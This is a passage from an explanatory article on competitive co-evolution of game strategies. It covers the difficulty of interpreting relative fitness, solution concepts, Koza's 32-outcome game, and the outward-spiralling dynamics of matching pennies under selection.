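# Co-evolution of two competing populations and the problem of relative fitness in the search for game strategies

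## What it means for two populations to select on each other

Competitive co-evolution is a method for finding good strategies in games and other contests. A computer breeds two populations of strategies at the same time, one for each side of the contest, and a strategy's chance of leaving offspring depends on its results against the other population. The method belongs to evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that uses variation and selection to search. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, dates its rise to 1990, when the computer scientist Daniel Hillis evolved sorting procedures against the lists they had to sort. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down what a good strategy looks like, as long as the winner can be identified. But a score earned against changing opponents is hard to interpret.

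### One population, then two

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm has a single population. Each member is a string of symbols, often ones and zeros, that encodes a candidate solution. The program starts with random strings and scores each with a fitness function, a fixed rule that assigns a number to a candidate. It then picks parents with a bias towards high scores. In tournament selection, for instance, it draws a few strings at random and lets the best one reproduce. Mutation randomly changes some symbols in the offspring, and crossover joins parts of two parents, so that 111111 and 000000, cut after the third place, give 111000. The offspring replace the old population and the cycle repeats. Small chance improvements accumulate over many generations, so the process can reach designs that no single random draw would plausibly produce.

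Evolutionary search depends on a fitness function, and for many problems nobody knows how to write one. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis, where a formula for ability is hard to imagine but counting matches won is easy. That count depends on the opponents, however. A programmer could fix a panel of opponents in advance, but if the panel is too weak or too strong, every candidate gets the same score. If all its players are right-handed, candidates can win by exploiting that without learning to play well in general. Cartlidge argues that choosing a panel free of both faults is as hard as writing the fitness function. Co-evolution instead lets the panel evolve along with the candidates.

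Describing the procedure exactly requires a few terms from game theory. A pure strategy specifies a move for every situation that can arise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of several pure strategies, and the player draws one of them before each game. The payoff g(x, y) is what strategy x earns against strategy y. It can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the chance of winning if the game involves luck. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff function describes both. The two sides' chances of winning add up to one instead of zero, but this makes no substantive difference.

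1. Create m random strategies x₁, …, xₘ for one side and n random strategies y₁, …, yₙ for the other.
2. Play the two populations against each other and record the payoffs.
3. Give each x its average payoff g against the y's, and give each y its average of 1 − g against the x's.
4. Select parents within each population separately, so that an x competes for offspring only with other x's.
5. Produce the next generation of each population by mutation and crossover.
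6. Return to step 2 with the new populations.

Each population is thus the other's environment. Researchers often call the two sides solutions and tests, or hosts and parasites. Playing the games usually takes the most computation. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* that with N strategies on each side, a full round takes N² games a generation, while a single game per strategy takes only N but makes the score depend heavily on which opponent the strategy happens to draw. Many programs therefore test each strategy against only a sample of opponents, or against the other side's champion from the previous generation.

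Evolving two populations against each other can be much faster than evolving each pair (x, y) as one long string. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) proves this for a problem in which x and y are strings of n bits, and solution x passes test y if it has at least as many ones as y. The hardest test is all ones, and only the all-ones solution passes it. A one-population algorithm that scores whole pairs gives every passing pair the same score of 1, so selection does not favour passing pairs with more ones. With near certainty, it needs time exponential in n to get close to the all-ones pair. The two-population algorithm alternates between tests and solutions. In one step it makes a batch of mutated tests and keeps one that does best against the current solution. In the next it makes a batch of mutated solutions and keeps one that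 does best against the current test. A test beats a solution only if it has more ones, and a solution passes only if it has at least as many ones as the test, so selection increases the number of ones in both strings, and the expected time is polynomial in n.

The proof assumes a low mutation rate and many offspring per step, and it starts both strings at all zeros. The problem is also a very easy one, because a solution with more ones passes every test that a solution with fewer ones passes. Benford and Lehre (2024), in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, bounded the number of simulated games that a co-evolutionary algorithm needs to find, with high probability, an optimal strategy in any impartial combinatorial game. In these games, both players have the same moves open to them. For many such games, the bound grows polynomially, or only somewhat faster,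 with the number of positions.

### Relative and absolute fitness

The score in step 3 is relative fitness. For a strategy x facing the current opponents y₁, …, yₙ it is

f(x) = (g(x, y₁) + g(x, y₂) + … + g(x, yₙ)) / n.

The relative fitness of a strategy x is its payoff against a mixed strategy whose probabilities are the proportions of each type in the opposing population. Absolute fitness measures x against a fixed standard, such as its result against a perfect opponent or its average against every possible opponent. John Koza used "relative fitness" in this sense in 1991. Population geneticists instead use "absolute fitness" for a type's number of offspring and "relative fitness" for that number scaled by the fittest type's.

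Relative fitness can change while the strategy stays the same, since the y's in the formula are different in every generation. This makes the plot most familiar in evolutionary computation, fitness over time, hard to interpret. A rise may mean that one population has improved, that the other has become worse, or that both are declining at different speeds. If both improve at the same rate, the curve is flat. Researchers who have no absolute measure rely on indirect evidence. For the video game Tron, Brandeis University's *Absolute or Relative Fitness* lists the length of games and the results against a human or one fixed program, and calls these indicators inconclusive.

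Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, studied a problem small enough to compute both relative fitness and a score on every possible test. The solutions were rules for deciding whether a row of nine binary cells starts with more ones or more zeros, and the tests were the 512 possible starting rows. They co-evolved 100 rules against 64 test rows for 200 generations and, in every generation, correlated the rules' relative fitness with their scores on all 512 rows. In a single run the correlation could turn negative for some generations, which means that selection was then favouring the worse rules. Yet co-evolution still found better rules than a one-population algorithm that tried every rule on all 512 rows, when both had used the same number of trials. Each co-evolutionary generation needed only an eighth as many trials, so co-evolution could run for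 more generations, which more than made up for the errors in selection. This result comes from one small problem, but it shows that relative fitness can mislead for a while and still be worth using.

### What counts as a better strategy

Absolute fitness needs a fixed standard, and more than one is possible. Suppose a game has three types of opponent, and three strategies have the following chances of beating them.

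| Strategy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Score against an 80/10/10 population | Even average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A leads when 80 per cent of the opposing population is type 1 and the rest is split evenly between the other two types. B leads on an even average over the three types, and C leads when strategies are ranked by their worst result. The strategies are the same in all three rankings, so which one is best depends on the opponents and the rule used to rank them.

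A solution concept is a rule for deciding which strategy counts as best. The computer scientist Sevan Ficici brought the term into the field. Under best worst case, the best strategy is the one whose lowest payoff is highest, which here is C. Under best average, also called maximum expected utility, it is the one with the highest mean payoff against all opponents, which here is B.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game with payoff g, the pair (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if g(x, y\*) ≤ g(x\*, y\*) ≤ g(x\*, y) for every x and y. In the example, C is an equilibrium strategy when the opponent plays type 1 half of the time, because A, B and C then all score 0.5 and every opponent type does equally well against C. A mixed strategy that plays A and B with equal probability is also an equilibrium strategy. Many games, such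 as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so the search has to produce a mixture.

Pareto dominance is a weaker criterion. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, and the solutions are the strategies that no other strategy dominates. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three survive. A common complaint about the concept is that it eliminates too few strategies. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, cites experiments by Ficici and Jordan Pollack in which over 75 per cent of the explored strategies were non-dominated, which gives selection little basis for choosing among them.

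Duplicate opponents, however, affect the average but not the Pareto comparison. Types 2 and 3 give identical results in the table. Removing type 3 changes no dominance relation, but it erases B's lead by making the evenly weighted averages of A, B and C equal. This matters for how many opponents a fair test needs. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, de Jong reports a proof that, for any set of candidates, a limited set of opponents can provide exactly the same Pareto evaluation as the complete set.

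Ficici also showed that solution concepts behave differently as the program discovers opponents one by one. Some are monotonic, which Miconi explains as a guarantee that a new champion that is better against all opponents met so far is also better against all opponents there are, so a deposed champion never returns. Best average is not monotonic, as the same example can show. If type 1 is the only known opponent, A is champion. Once types 2 and 3 appear, B replaces it. If two more types then appear that behave like type 1, A wins three matches in five to B's two and becomes champion again. If the program never discards any information, Nash equilibrium is monotonic, and under certain conditions Pareto dominance is too, but keeping all the information can require too many resources to be practical.

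Researchers have not agreed on which criterion to use. Miconi prefers best average in practice because it is simple and matches what most people mean by a stronger player. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which compares methods on simulated robots, also uses it. Theorists who study runtime usually measure the time an algorithm takes to reach the Nash equilibrium, which is how *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) defines runtime. Miconi complains that most of the early literature named no criterion, so a claim of improvement could mean several things.

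### Progress, arms races and the Red Queen

Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents against which strategies are compared. Progress is local if new strategies are better than their ancestors against the current opponents, historical if they are better against all the opponents met so far, and global if they are better against all possible opponents.

The example shows how these can differ. Suppose the opposing population is 10/45/45 in one generation and 80/10/10 in the next, and A replaces B in the second. Against the current opponents, this is a gain from 0.2 to 0.8. Against the two generations pooled, it is a loss from 0.55 to 0.45, and against all three types equally, a larger loss from 0.67 to 0.33. If the earlier generation had also been mostly type 1, A would have been better than B historically too, but still worse globally.

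Selection acts on current results, so it directly produces only local progress. Anything more needs another cause, which early researchers hoped an arms race would provide. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs used the term in 1979 for a contest in which each side's improvement forces improvement in the other. Modern predators may catch modern prey no more often than Eocene predators caught theirs some 40 million years ago, but if the arms race was real, modern predators would slaughter Eocene prey. Lehre and Lin's bit strings are in an arms race of this kind.

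Dawkins and Krebs did not expect every contest to go this way, and they listed four long-term outcomes: one side goes extinct, one side reaches its optimum and keeps the other from reaching its own, both settle at a local optimum, or both cycle endlessly.

In the Red Queen effect, a population adapts constantly, but its opponents' adaptation cancels out the gains. Leigh Van Valen proposed the idea in 1973 to explain why a group of species seems as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. Its rivals and enemies keep changing, so it must keep adapting merely to survive, like the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in place. In a co-evolutionary run, the effect appears as a flat score. Many authors take this to mean stagnation, but Miconi points out that for Van Valen staying in place meant staying alive, which is compatible with long-term improvement.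 Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, also uses the name loosely, applying it to a different failure, disengagement.

Three failures recur often enough to have names of their own.

- Cycling: the populations repeatedly drop and rediscover the same strategies, as could happen in the example, where type 2 beats A, B beats type 2, type 1 beats B, and A beats type 1.
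- Disengagement: one population wins so completely that scores no longer tell its opponents apart, and selection stops.
- Overspecialisation: strategies improve at what current opponents test and lose ability elsewhere, like tennis players who hit ever harder against slow opponents while their accuracy and stamina decay.

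## Koza's 32-outcome game: two populations that find perfect play

An early experiment succeeded despite these failures, on a game small enough to solve by hand. In 1991 Koza, in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, bred one population of programs for each side of a five-move game and scored each program only by its average payoff against the other population. Perfect players appeared and multiplied on both sides. Because perfect play in this game is known, we can directly compare the scores used for selection with the real quality of the strategies.

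### The game and its value

Players X and O take turns for five moves, starting with X. Every move is either left (L) or right (R), and both players see all earlier moves. The game has 32 possible endings, each worth a different number of points from 1 to 32. O gives X that many points, so X wants a high-scoring ending and O wants a low-scoring one.

A minimax strategy picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome, assuming the opponent replies as well as possible. Backward induction finds this strategy by working from the last move to the first. Each row of the table shows one possible sequence of the first three moves. O then moves left or right, and X picks one of the two remaining endings.

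| First three moves (X, O, X) | Endings if O goes left | Endings if O goes right | X would take | O therefore allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L | 32, 31 | 15, 16 | 32 or 16 | 16 |
| L, L, R | 7, 8 | 24, 23 | 8 or 24 | 8 |
| L, R, L | 3, 4 | 20, 19 | 4 or 20 | 4 |
| L, R, R | 28, 27 | 11, 12 | 28 or 12 | 12 |
| R, L, L | 1, 2 | 18, 17 | 2 or 18 | 2 |
| R, L, R | 26, 25 | 9, 10 | 26 or 10 | 10 |
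| R, R, L | 30, 29 | 13, 14 | 30 or 14 | 14 |
| R, R, R | 5, 6 | 22, 21 | 6 or 22 | 6 |

The last column gives the value of each position after three moves. One step earlier, X chooses between neighbouring rows and takes the larger value: 16 after L, L; 12 after L, R; 10 after R, L; and 14 after R, R. One step before that, O takes the smaller value, which is 12 if X opened left and 10 if X opened right. X therefore opens left, and the value of the game is 12, meaning that X can guarantee at least 12 and O can prevent X from getting more.

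Perfect play follows one short rule for each player. X opens left and from then on copies O's latest move. O answers the opening with the opposite move and then copies X's second move. Some mistakes lose far more points than others. If both sides play correctly afterwards, O loses 4 points for a wrong first move and 16 for a wrong second move. X loses 2 points for a wrong opening, 8 for a wrong second move and only 1 for a wrong last move.

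### Strategies as programs

Koza used genetic programming, a form of evolutionary computation in which the members of the population are programs of varying size and shape instead of strings of fixed length. Here each program is a nest of three-way branches that ends in the moves L and R. The branch `COM1`, for example, looks at O's first move. It has three arguments: the program follows the first if O has not yet moved, the second if O went left and the third if O went right. `COM2` does the same for O's second move, and `CXM1` and `CXM2` for X's first two moves. The perfect X strategy is

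`(COM2 (COM1 L L R) L R)`.

Before O's second move, the program follows the inner branch, which plays left first and then copies O's first move. After O's second move, the program copies that move instead.

Crossover swaps a branch of one parent program with a branch of another, which always yields two working programs. Koza produced 90 per cent of each new generation this way, copied the other 10 per cent unchanged, and used no mutation. A program's chance of selection was proportional to its fitness. Each population held 300 programs, and every X program played every O program, for a total of 90,000 games per generation. In their patent on the method, *Non-linear genetic process for use with plural co-evolving populations*, Koza and Rice point out that the computer can store these results and use them to score both sides.

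Koza illustrated the weakness of relative fitness with a population of boxers who throw only left punches. An opponent who can defend only against left punches would have high relative fitness against them, but would do moderately well at best against a boxer who punches with both hands.

### The run

Koza computed absolute fitness separately to describe the run, and the algorithm never used it. He defined it as a strategy's payoff against the opponent's minimax strategy, but in practice he used a stricter test. He played each X strategy against all four possible pairs of O moves, and each O strategy against all eight possible sequences of X moves. The stricter test matters because the best program on each side in the random starting generation already reached 12 against a perfect opponent. The X program guaranteed at least 12 against any opponent, and its only flaw was taking 27 instead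 of 28 if O went right and then left. The O program replied wrongly if X opened right, and could then lose 14.

The table gives the figures that Koza printed for the best programs, and the number of perfect programs in each population of 300.

| Generation | Score of best X | Perfect X | Score of best O | Perfect O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.08 | 0 | 7.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.28 | 0 | 7.18 | 1 |
| 14 | 18.11 | 1 | not given | 107 |
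| 38 | 19.11 | 74 | 10.47 | 188 |

The last row shows the scores of the perfect programs. The first perfect O appeared after one round of breeding, and the number of perfect Os kept rising through generation 14. The first perfect X did not appear until generation 14, and its type spread more slowly and unevenly, falling from 43 copies in generation 25 to 32 in generation 26.

The number of points lost through each mistake probably explains much of this difference. Four of the seven situations that an X strategy must cover are last moves, where an error loses one point. Eight X strategies guarantee 12 points, and seven of them are imperfect only because they sometimes lose that one point. They can lose it only if O has already made a mistake, so the more perfect O players there were, the less selection favoured the perfect X strategy over the other seven. In contrast, only the perfect O strategy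 is guaranteed to hold X to 12 points.

### Scores that worsened as play improved

For O, a lower score is better. The perfect O strategy averaged 7.18 in generation 1 and 10.47 in generation 38, although it made exactly the same moves. Its score worsened because its opponents had improved and gave away fewer points. The later score is even worse than the 7.57 of the best O program in generation 0, which was imperfect. Someone who had only the O scores would wrongly conclude that O had become worse at the game. If the whole X population had become perfect, the O score would have risen to 12 and stayed there.

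The X scores are harder to accept as printed. In generation 38, a perfect X earned exactly 12 points from each of the 188 perfect O programs, or 2,256 points. An average of 19.11 over 300 games requires about 5,733 points, so the other 112 opponents would have had to concede about 31 each. This is possible but very unlikely. Against a perfect X, O's four possible pairs of moves concede 32, 16, 28 and 12 points. To reach an average of 31, at least 85 of the 112 would have had to go left twice, which is O's worst play. Random players would have conceded 22 on average, giving X a score of 15.7. It is hard to see how 38 generations of selection for conceding fewer points could leave so many O programs that played much worse than chance.

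Koza explains that the scores differ from 12 because the opposing populations had not fully converged. That accounts for an X score above 12, but not for one so far above it. The X score of 10.08 in generation 0 cannot be an average payoff, because the program with that score earns 32, 16, 27 or 12, depending on O's moves.

The figures would make sense if the X scores were shortfalls from the maximum of 32. The generation-0 program would then have earned 21.92, close to the 21.75 it would earn against random moves. The perfect X of generation 38 would have earned 12.89, which would require the 112 imperfect opponents to concede a plausible 14.4 each. This is a guess, because Koza defines relative fitness as the average payoff and doesn't mention converting it. If it is correct, the best X player's earnings fell by about nine points while its play went from nearly perfect to perfect, and relative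 fitness was misleading for both X and O. The main result stands because neither the O scores nor the counts of perfect programs need this correction.

### Why relative fitness was enough

Selection on relative fitness could have gone wrong even in this game. Suppose most X programs open left and then always go right. An O program that goes left twice concedes 8 to them, while the perfect O concedes 12, so selection would favour the worse program. Like Koza's boxer, this program is vulnerable to a better opponent, since it would concede 32 to a perfect X. But once it became common, an X program that copied O's moves would earn 32 from it where the others earned 8, and would spread. O programs that went left twice would then do badly.

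This correction can end in perfect play because the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. For games without one, such as matching pennies, the subject of the next section, Koza and Rice suggested that the population could serve as the mixed strategy, with the player drawing a program from it at random. The 32-outcome run does not test that idea.

Variety among the opponents also helped. Koza and Rice argue that imperfect players drive the other side towards perfect play. A perfect X scores 12 against an O program that always goes right, the same as it scores against the perfect O. Only weaker opponents expose the difference between the two O programs, because an X that opens right can score up to 22 against the one that always goes right. A population of 300 random programs contained many kinds of mistake, and since every program met every opponent, no score depended on which opponents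 a program happened to face.

The game is so small that X has only 128 plans that differ in play, and O has 64. Playing every X plan against every O plan would take 8,192 games, and one generation of the experiment played about eleven times that many. Backward induction needs just 31 comparisons. If one drew 300 plans for each side with equal probability, the draw would include the perfect O plan about 99 per cent of the time and the perfect X plan about 90 per cent. Random programs do not cover the plans evenly, and Koza's starting populations contained neither perfect plan. Still, the run is weak evidence that co-evolution can search well. It is better evidence that selection by relative fitness can pick out a perfect strategy once one appears, and multiply it. Koza also describes only one run of this experiment, whereas he gives success rates over 111 runs for the paper's other two problems.

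In a game such as chess, a pure perfect strategy exists for each side, but the other conditions do not hold. No population can contain an opponent for every possible mistake, and programs can often play only a sample of the existing opponents. A weakness that no current opponent exploits therefore does not lower a program's fitness.

Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023) proved in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* that a pure equilibrium does not guarantee success either. In the simplest version of their game, one side picks a whole number x and the other a whole number y, and the payoff to x is x times y. The equilibrium is zero for both. In each generation, the algorithm makes a batch of mutated copies of the current x and another of the current y, plays every x against every y and keeps the best on each side. If it scores them by average payoff and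 the y's add up to more than zero, the largest x always wins, however far it is from zero. When the x's are large, the most negative y wins, and once the y's are negative, the most negative x wins. The pair circles the equilibrium and on average moves further from it with each lap. With probability close to 1, the time to reach the equilibrium grows exponentially with the starting distance.

Hevia Fajardo and Lehre also proved that the time is polynomial if each copy's score is its worst result and the algorithm generates the copies in a fixed, non-random way. Worst-result scoring would have been less useful in Koza's game, because the best X program of generation 0 and the perfect X program both have a worst possible result of 12. Only an average can separate them, because it counts the extra point won from a careless opponent.

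### A pursuit game with a known best opponent

The same 1991 paper includes an experiment that avoids the problem of shifting scores. A pursuer moving at speed 1 chases an evader moving at speed 0.67 across an open plane, and catches it by coming within 0.5 of it. Both choose a new direction at every time step. The best pursuer heads straight for the evader, and the best evader runs directly away. Because Koza knew this, he could breed a single population of 500 pursuers against a perfect evader. Each pursuer's score was its total time to capture from ten random starting positions, with a limit of 100 steps for each.

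The opponent never changed, so a better score on these ten positions meant that the pursuer had improved against perfect evasion. Early pursuers typically caught the evader from two to four of the positions, and later ones from more. In one run, a program from generation 17 caught the evader from all ten, and then from all of another 1,000. Its formula, built from arithmetic and the exponential function, approximates the angle towards the evader. Of 111 runs, 55 per cent produced a successful pursuer within 51 generations, so six independent runs give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

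Koza bred a perfect evader in the same way, against a perfect pursuer. This method requires a perfect player for one side before the search for the other can begin, and for most games neither is available. Koza calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard for a program to learn without a strong opponent, as it is for a newcomer to chess or checkers. He used co-evolution to avoid the problem, as did Hillis. Koza and Rice report that co-evolving pursuers and evaders also produced two populations made up largely of perfect players, but they give no success rate or number of generations to compare with the 55 per cent.

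## Matching pennies: two populations that circle an equilibrium

Matching pennies is the simplest game without an equilibrium in pure strategies. Players A and B each show heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. A player who always shows the same side can lose every game, so in the only equilibrium both players show heads with probability 1/2. For a whole population to serve as the mixed strategy, as Koza and Rice suggested, half of each population must play heads. Selection by relative fitness does not produce that split, although the average over many generations comes close. The game is small enough to work this out on paper.

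No individual in this game is better than any other. Heads and tails each win half their games against an even mix of opponents and none against an opponent that always beats them, so only the mixture can be good or bad. If a share x of population A plays heads, a player who picks a member of A at random wins with a probability of at least the smaller of x and 1 − x, whatever B does. This minimum can serve as A's absolute fitness, and it is highest, at one half, when x = 1/2.

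### Selection in continuous time

Let y be the share of B that plays heads, and count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Heads then earns A an average of y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2y. In the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, the share of each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff of its population. For heads in A, this difference is 2(1 − x)(2y − 1). B's payoffs have the opposite sign, so the two populations follow

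dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Heads spreads in A while most of B plays heads, and declines in B while most of A plays heads. If most of A plays heads and B is evenly split, B shifts towards tails, which makes tails profitable for A. Once most of A plays tails, heads becomes profitable for B, and once most of B plays heads, it becomes profitable for A again.

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) shows whether this chase closes in on the equilibrium. It equals 1/16 when both shares are 1/2, and it falls to zero when either population consists of a single type. Its logarithm changes at the rate

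(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt + (1 − 2y)/(y(1 − y)) · dy/dt
= −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) + 2(2y − 1)(2x − 1) = 0.

The product therefore never changes. Each value below 1/16 corresponds to a closed loop around (1/2, 1/2), and the populations travel around their loop forever. If they start at (0.70, 0.50), both shares keep swinging between 0.30 and 0.70.

The average over time behaves much better. Dividing the first equation by x(1 − x) gives the rate at which the log-odds of heads in A change:

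d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2(2y − 1).

After a full lap, x is back where it started, so the left side adds up to zero. The average of 2y − 1 over the lap must then also be zero, so y averages exactly 1/2. B's equation gives the same result for x. Over a long run, the unfinished lap at the end matters less and less, and both averages approach the equilibrium.

### Separate generations spiral outwards

Evolutionary algorithms work in separate generations. Suppose that a win is worth 2 points and a loss 1, and that each type leaves offspring in proportion to its average score. Heads then scores 1 + y in A and tails 2 − y, while in B heads scores 2 − x and tails 1 + x. The next shares are

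x′ = x(1 + y) / (x(1 + y) + (1 − x)(2 − y))

y′ = y(2 − x) / (y(2 − x) + (1 − y)(1 + x)).

At (0.70, 0.50), heads and tails both score 1.5 in A, so x stays at 0.70. In B, heads scores 1.3 and tails 1.7, so y falls to 0.43. The table covers slightly more than one cycle.

| Generation | Heads in A | Heads in B | Product | Games A wins | Games A is sure to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0525 | 50% | 30% |
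| 1 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.0516 | 47% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.0506 | 45% | 32% |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.0434 | 58% | 28% |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.0359 | 38% | 25% |
| 19 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.0265 | 67% | 18% |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.0221 | 45% | 10% |

The path spirals away from the equilibrium. The last two columns also show that relative fitness can be a poor measure of quality. In generation 19, A wins more of its games than at any earlier point, but its guarantee has dropped from 30 to 18 per cent.

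In continuous time, A would start to abandon heads as soon as B began to favour tails, and x would have fallen to 0.69 by the time y reached 0.43. With separate generations, A's parents are chosen by their results against the old B, so x has not changed after the first step. Each generation moves in a straight line in the loop's direction at the start of the step, and because the loop curves, the step ends outside it.

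For these payoffs the outward movement never pauses. If u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2, one generation multiplies the product by

(9/4 − u²)(9/4 − v²) / (9/4 − 4u²v²)²,

which is less than 1 everywhere except at the equilibrium itself, as long as both types survive in both populations. Close to the equilibrium, a lap takes about 20 generations and multiplies the distance by 2.8. Weaker selection slows the spiral without reversing it. If a win is worth only 1.1 points, a lap takes about 132 generations and the distance grows by 16 per cent. The timing of selection matters more. If B chose its parents after meeting A's new generation, small displacements would, to a first approximation, neither grow nor shrink.

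Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a general theorem that covers this behaviour. In their model, each player chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their weights, and after every round multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with the strategy's payoff. This works the same way as selection, and the rule used in the table is the linear version, which they also consider. They measured distance from the equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In matching pennies it equals −½ ln(16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)), so it rises exactly when the product falls. They proved that in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, this distance never shrinks and play moves towards the boundary, where some strategies have almost vanished.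 If no equilibrium uses every strategy, play approaches the smallest set of strategies that contains all the equilibria, and moves away from equilibrium within that set.

The result also holds for players with different step sizes, for step sizes that decrease over time, and for networks of more than two players. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) proved that the strategies move towards the boundary for every constant step size. The table shows why, even in the smallest example, the step-by-step process does not keep returning close to its starting point. Some researchers had expected it to do so, as the replicator equation does.

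### Finite populations and mutation

The equations treat the populations as infinitely large. In a population of 100, the random choice of parents alone typically moves the share of heads by about five percentage points per generation. Even a run that starts exactly at the equilibrium therefore leaves it, and selection then amplifies the displacement. In a finite population, a type also cannot fall below one individual without disappearing, so sooner or later one type dies out. If tails disappears from A, then B, provided it still has tails players, shifts entirely to tails and wins every game. All members of A now score the same, so selection has no differences to act on and the cycling gives way to disengagement.

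Mutation can restore a lost type, and it also pulls the shares back towards an even split. If a fraction m of offspring switch sides, the distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2m each generation. Near the equilibrium, selection increases that distance by 5.4 per cent per generation when a win is worth 2. Mutation therefore prevents the spiral if more than about 2.6 per cent of offspring switch. With less mutation, the populations keep circling at a distance where the two effects balance. This remedy works only because random switching leads to an even split, which happens to be the equilibrium of this game. In a game whose equilibrium required 80 per cent heads, the same mutation would pull the population away from it.

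A larger population reduces the noise but does not give the search a direction. Funes and Pujals found something similar in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. They studied a single champion, a point in the plane, that is replaced by any random mutant that beats it. If the directions in which a mutant can win balance out exactly, the champion wanders at random, even when its replacement is the winner of a tournament among many mutants.

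Another possible remedy is to let each individual carry its own mixed strategy. An individual that plays heads with probability p wins py + (1 − p)(1 − y) of its games. This is linear in p, so selection favours the individuals with the most extreme p unless y is exactly 1/2, in which case all values of p score the same. Halck and Dahl (2000), in *Asymmetric Co-evolution for Imperfect-Information Zero-Sum Games*, identified this as a general obstacle. At a mixed equilibrium, a side that deviates gains nothing, but it also loses nothing as long as it uses only strategies from the optimal mixture, so nothing would keep two populations at the optimum even if they reached it. Scoring individuals by their worst result instead of their total does not remove the problem.

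Halck and Dahl's solution treats the two populations differently. Individuals in one population can play mixed strategies, while those in the other play only pure strategies. The algorithm stores the most damaging pure strategies it finds and scores each mixing individual by its worst result against this store. In matching pennies, the store would soon contain both heads and tails. An individual's score would then be the smaller of p and 1 − p, and selection would favour p = 1/2. Halck and Dahl tested the method on a harder game in which both players name a number from 1 to 30. The higher number wins the difference, unless the lower number is one below it, in which case the lower number wins the sum. Optimal play mixes the numbers from 22 to 30 in unequal proportions. They report that the asymmetric method worked well.

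### Why the average is better than the last generation

Programmers usually take the result of a run from its last generation. In matching pennies, that generation is just the point the spiral had reached when the run stopped, and running longer does not help. For zero-sum games whose only equilibrium uses every strategy, Cheung proved that with small step sizes, the shares of at least two strategies repeatedly rise above some fixed level and repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero.

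Pooling the generations gives a much better strategy. Over generations 0 to 21 of the run in the table, heads averages 0.51 in A and 0.55 in B. A player who picks a generation at random, and then a random member of A from that generation, is sure to win at least 49 per cent of games. A player who draws only from generation 22 is sure of only 10 per cent. Pooling requires storing the old populations but no new search.

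Averaging works more generally when both players have low regret. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play than the player did. Suppose that neither player's regret per round exceeds r. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies of A and B, and let G be what A earned per round. Then no strategy earns A more than G + r against ȳ, and no strategy of B holds x̄ below G − r. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2r per round by switching from the averages, so the averages are an approximate equilibrium even if the play itself never settles down.

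For multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, the standard bound on regret per round levels off at an amount proportional to the step, so it guarantees only an approximate equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves a stronger result for games with two strategies per side. It studies gradient descent with a fixed step, a related rule in which each player shifts probability in proportion to the payoff difference, and shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret per round therefore goes to zero, and the players' average strategies converge to the equilibrium even though play itself moves away from it, a movement that the proof uses.

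A modified update rule can also make the last-round strategies converge. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved this for an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts those of the round before. This makes each player respond to the direction in which the opponent's strategy is changing, which corrects the delay that caused the spiral. Ordinary selection lacks this correction, and averaging is easier to add to an evolutionary algorithm. Fictitious play, in which each side trains against the opponent's average past behaviour, uses averaging.

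### How long a search takes to find an equilibrium

Matching pennies needs no search, because both strategies are present from the start. Theorists have studied larger versions in which mutation must first discover the equilibrium. The standard example gives each side a string of n bits. If |x| is the number of ones in x, the payoff to x is

g(x, y) = (|x| − βn)(|y| − αn) − αβn²,

where α and β are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The game is called Bilinear, since the payoff is a straight line in |x| for any fixed y, and in |y| for any fixed x. With a single bit and α = β = 1/2, it is matching pennies. With longer strings it has a pure equilibrium, in which x has βn ones and y has αn, provided that these are whole numbers. The populations still tend to circle it. When y has more than αn ones, x gains by adding ones, and when x has more than βn ones, y gains by removing them.

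Lehre (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, gave the first running-time proof for competitive co-evolution with populations. His algorithm, PDCoEA, selects pairs of opponents instead of scoring individuals. It builds each generation as follows:

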